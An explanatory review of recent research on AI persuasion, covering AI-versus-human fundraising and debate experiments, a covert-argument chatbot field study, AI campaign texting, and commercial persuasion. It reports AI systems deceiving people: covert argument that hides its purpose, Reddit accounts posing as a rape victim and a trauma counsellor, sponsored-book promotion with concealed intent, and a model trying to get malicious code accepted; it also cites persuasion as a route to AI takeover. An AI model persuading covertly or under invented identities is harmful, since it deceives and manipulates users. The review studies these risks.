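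Most of the AI's advantage seems to have come from larger gifts. The share of people who gave something was 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, and those who gave donated an average of 12.9p more. The success rate that Nozue and colleagues used would not have measured this difference in gift size.

In this experiment, the researchers prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to use one strategy, which they call "impact-efficacy" information. The model was instructed to share concrete facts about how an individual donation leads to measurable results. This instruction is narrower than the facts and evidence prompt.

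The researchers took the strategy from *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), an earlier study by some of the same people. In that study, participants talked with a model about one of eight issues, each linked to a real UK petition and the organisation behind it. The conversations raised petition signing by 19.7 percentage points. But a conversation's effect on attitudes didn't predict its effect on behaviour, and giving people more information didn't explain why they acted. The prompt that changes opinions most may therefore be a poor choice for raising money.

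That study also compared eight prompts designed to get people to act. One was a free-choice prompt, but the researchers chose impact-efficacy for the contest with the canvassers. They evidently didn't think the model needed a mixture of strategies, although a single strategy also makes an experiment easier to interpret.

Hackenburg and colleagues asked persuadees to rate their partner on seven mechanisms that might encourage giving, including emotion, anticipated regret and information about impact. The AI scored higher than the canvassers on all seven. Its largest lead, 15.0 points, was on helping people plan when and how to act, followed by 12.6 points on building from small commitments to larger ones. Its lead on impact-efficacy, the strategy in its prompt, was 10.3 points. Nobody has published a count of the strategies that the AI and the canvassers actually used.

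The researchers caution that people who feel convinced may rate everything about their partner more highly, so these ratings may not show that the AI used a wide range of strategies after being told to use one. The AI also scored higher on empathy and on being enjoyable to talk to, as one would expect if people had a good impression of it overall. Labelling the strategies in each transcript would better test whether the AI's appeals were more varied.

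The experiment also can't show how much the prompt contributed, because every AI conversation used the same one. The AI might have beaten the canvassers with a different strategy or with none.

The small stakes are another limitation. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that the canvassers were competing for fractions of a pound, so the results may be weak evidence about ordinary donations. AppcoUK's figures for Save the Children work out at about £36.50 per donor. Giving away part of an unexpected bonus is also easier than paying from one's own account. The canvassers also had to type instead of talking.

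About four and a half months later, the researchers gave the same people another £1 and let them choose again. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second decision.

### Holding the AI to human speed

The human debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI's averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second. To find out how much this mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues tried improving the debaters and handicapping the AI.

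For the coaching, 43 debaters spent two four-hour sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could talk with it, read its prompt and see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener. They could also see what the AI would have written at any point in an old conversation. Afterwards, their messages were 19% longer and they made 54% more fact-checkable claims. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, with an interval of −0.5 to 2.5, so the coaching may not have made them more persuasive.

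The handicapped AI kept the same information prompt, but its replies averaged 55 words and arrived after about 92 seconds. It persuaded people 4.2 points less than the unrestricted AI and tied with the coached debaters (difference 0.0 points, interval −1.7 to 1.6). The restriction cut its claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Persuadees' ratings of how much they had learned and how strong the arguments were fell by about 12 points, roughly twice as much as their ratings of feeling understood or enjoying the conversation did.

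This is good evidence that the amount a persuader can say matters, because the researchers changed it without changing the strategy in the prompt. The 4.2-point loss is about three times the gain from the free-choice prompt in the 2025 experiments, but the comparison is rough because the restriction was severe and the experiments used different models. The researchers also cut the length and slowed the replies at the same time, so we can't tell which contributed more to the loss.

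The number of claims per conversation explained 89% of the variation in persuasion across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. After the researchers adjusted for it, the AI had no clear advantage. But it can't be the whole explanation. Coaching increased the debaters' count by 54%, or about 1.6 claims, which implies that they then made fewer than five per conversation. The handicapped AI made about 12 and was no more persuasive than they were. These counts come from different versions of the paper, the later one titled *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, so they may not be strictly comparable.

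The researchers suggest three reasons why more claims might persuade. Each claim could add a little, a long list could simply make the case look strong, or someone who hears many arguments could be more likely to hear the one that matters to them. The third would be a benefit of varied arguments rather than varied strategies. A persuader could make ten different arguments about a policy, covering its cost, its fairness and its results elsewhere, and all ten would be classified as logical appeals.

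Quantity and variety are hard to separate here, because a 300-word message has room for several kinds of appeal, while a 50-word one may have room for only one. An experiment could separate them by fixing the length and the number of claims, then randomly assigning the persuader to support one argument with many facts or to make many arguments with one fact each. If making many arguments worked better, part of the benefit of information would come from variety.

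In the 2025 experiments, only accurate claims were clearly associated with more persuasion, but Hackenburg and colleagues now find that accurate and inaccurate claims are about equally associated with it. Persuadees were very bad at noticing errors. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the partner had lied or made things up.

The effects on opinions also faded, though the AI's did not disappear completely. When the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, typically ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

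### Eight weeks of covert argument

All of these people had agreed to discuss a subject that the researchers chose. Kalla tested persuasion without that agreement in an eight-week field experiment, in which 3,160 people used one of two chatbots. One was built to argue against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally, without revealing its purpose. The other was unmodified, and some of its users finished with a single, openly persuasive conversation.

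Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation shifted them by 0.36. A standard deviation measures how widely people's attitudes are spread. If attitudes follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.36 would move someone from the middle of the group to above 64% of it, and a shift of 0.034 would move them to above 51%. On a question with two answers, the open conversation's effect was equivalent to 21 percentage points and the covert argument's to 1 point.

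The covert effect may well be zero. If the experiment had three groups of equal size, the standard error of the difference between any two would be about 0.04 before any adjustment for people's earlier views. Even at the top of the resulting interval, about 0.12, eight weeks of covert argument would have had only a third of the effect of one open conversation.

The most likely reason for the gap is that few users saw the covert chatbot's arguments. It could argue only when the user raised the policy, and most people probably don't discuss economic policy with a chatbot very often. If, for illustration, a tenth of users raised the policy and each moved by 0.36 standard deviations, the average over all users would be 0.036, close to the result that Kalla reports. A prompt that was 16% more persuasive, the gain from free choice in the 2025 experiments, would raise the average only to 0.042.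 With the original prompt, the average would be 0.18 if half of users raised the policy.

Mathematically, doubling the number of people who hear an argument has the same effect as doubling its persuasiveness. But the known differences in persuasiveness between prompts are mostly a few tens of percent, while audience size can vary a hundredfold.

Other differences between the conditions may have contributed. A chatbot that must hide its purpose can't argue as forcefully, and any effect from the early weeks had time to fade. Disclosing the intent to persuade is unlikely to explain the gap by itself, since disclosure usually makes persuasion less effective. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, it cut the effect from 12.6 points to 6.3.

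Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. This seems right for politics. But the experiment covered only one economic policy, and people may ask chatbots much more often about their health or what to buy.

Weeks of use would also test the effect of variety better than a ten-minute conversation. Someone who hears the same emotional appeal every few days has far more opportunity to tire of it than someone who hears it twice in one sitting. Researchers would need a topic that comes up often and two chatbots that raise it equally often, one using a single kind of appeal and the other using several.

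### Does persuasion in experiments carry over to the world?

People who doubt that AI persuasion has much influence today mostly accept the experimental results, but they argue that the experiments remove the hardest part of persuasion, getting someone's attention. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. An AI conversation costs very little to produce, so most of the $48 to $75 is presumably spent on getting people's attention.

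CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes campaigns in the 2026 US midterm elections using chatbots to text voters, in some cases to change their minds. The systems can hold thousands of conversations a day. But *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) points to one campaign in which only 1.7% of the targeted voters replied, and only 10 to 20% of those who replied stayed in the conversation for an hour or more.

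Out of 10,000 voters, that is 170 replies and 17 to 34 long conversations. Even if all 170 people shifted as much as those in Kalla's open conversations, only about 36 more of them would agree with the campaign on a policy. Their votes would be harder to change, judging by the small effects in the experiment on the 2024 presidential race.

Tadepalli also argues from the election results. Republicans accounted for about 90% of spending on AI-generated advertisements, yet polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points. This is much weaker evidence, because Republicans might have done even worse without the advertisements. An AI-generated video is also very different from a conversation that answers the viewer's objections.

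His evidence on foreign propaganda is more direct but older. OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations, published in 2024, described five that used its models. None reached many real people, and some had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts. The report can't show what current models could do.

An experiment on Reddit is harder to dismiss. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran undisclosed AI accounts on the Change My View forum. According to an article by Linch for the research organisation Forethought, the accounts were better at changing minds than about 98% of the forum's real users. The accounts also posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

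*How Far Did They Go?* (2026), an analysis of the accounts' comments, describes how moderators and users objected to the invented identities and to the profiling of users without their consent. Reddit banned the accounts, and the Zurich researchers' preprint is no longer available. The invented identities also make the experiment a poor guide to honest persuasion, because a chatbot that claims to have lived through something can persuade people with a personal story it couldn't honestly tell.

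The Reddit result is still compatible with the argument about attention. People post on Change My View because they want others to challenge their opinions, so the accounts already had an audience. The experiment shows that an AI can be persuasive outside a paid survey when people are ready to listen, but not that it can reach people who aren't.

Shopping is a more worrying case, because customers start the conversation themselves by asking the chatbot for advice. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), people made a low-stakes choice. They picked a book from a real catalogue and could later keep it or take $1 instead. When the chatbot promoted sponsored books, 61.2% of people chose one, far more than when those books only had prominent placement. Only 17.9% detected the persuasion, and that fell to 9.5% when the chatbot concealed its intent.

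The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has run dozens of studies on how AI influences people, with more than 80,000 participants in all. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) also lists cases outside those studies, including extremist groups that use AI to expand recruitment and state-linked workers who use it to get hired under false identities. In one of the institute's own tests, a model working on a cybersecurity challenge tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. AISI acknowledges that such examples don't show how effective the attempts are.

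Part of the disagreement is about timing. Linch gives more weight to the lack of visible effects than to the experiments, and places today's AI between an average person and an average professional at persuasion, broadly defined to include building relationships and shaping what people pay attention to. Two months later, in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, Linch (2026) argued that models could soon persuade better than the best humans and that this ability could be important in an AI takeover. These views are compatible, because a low reply rate to campaign texts in 2026 is weak evidence about a future system that millions of people already trust and consult every day.
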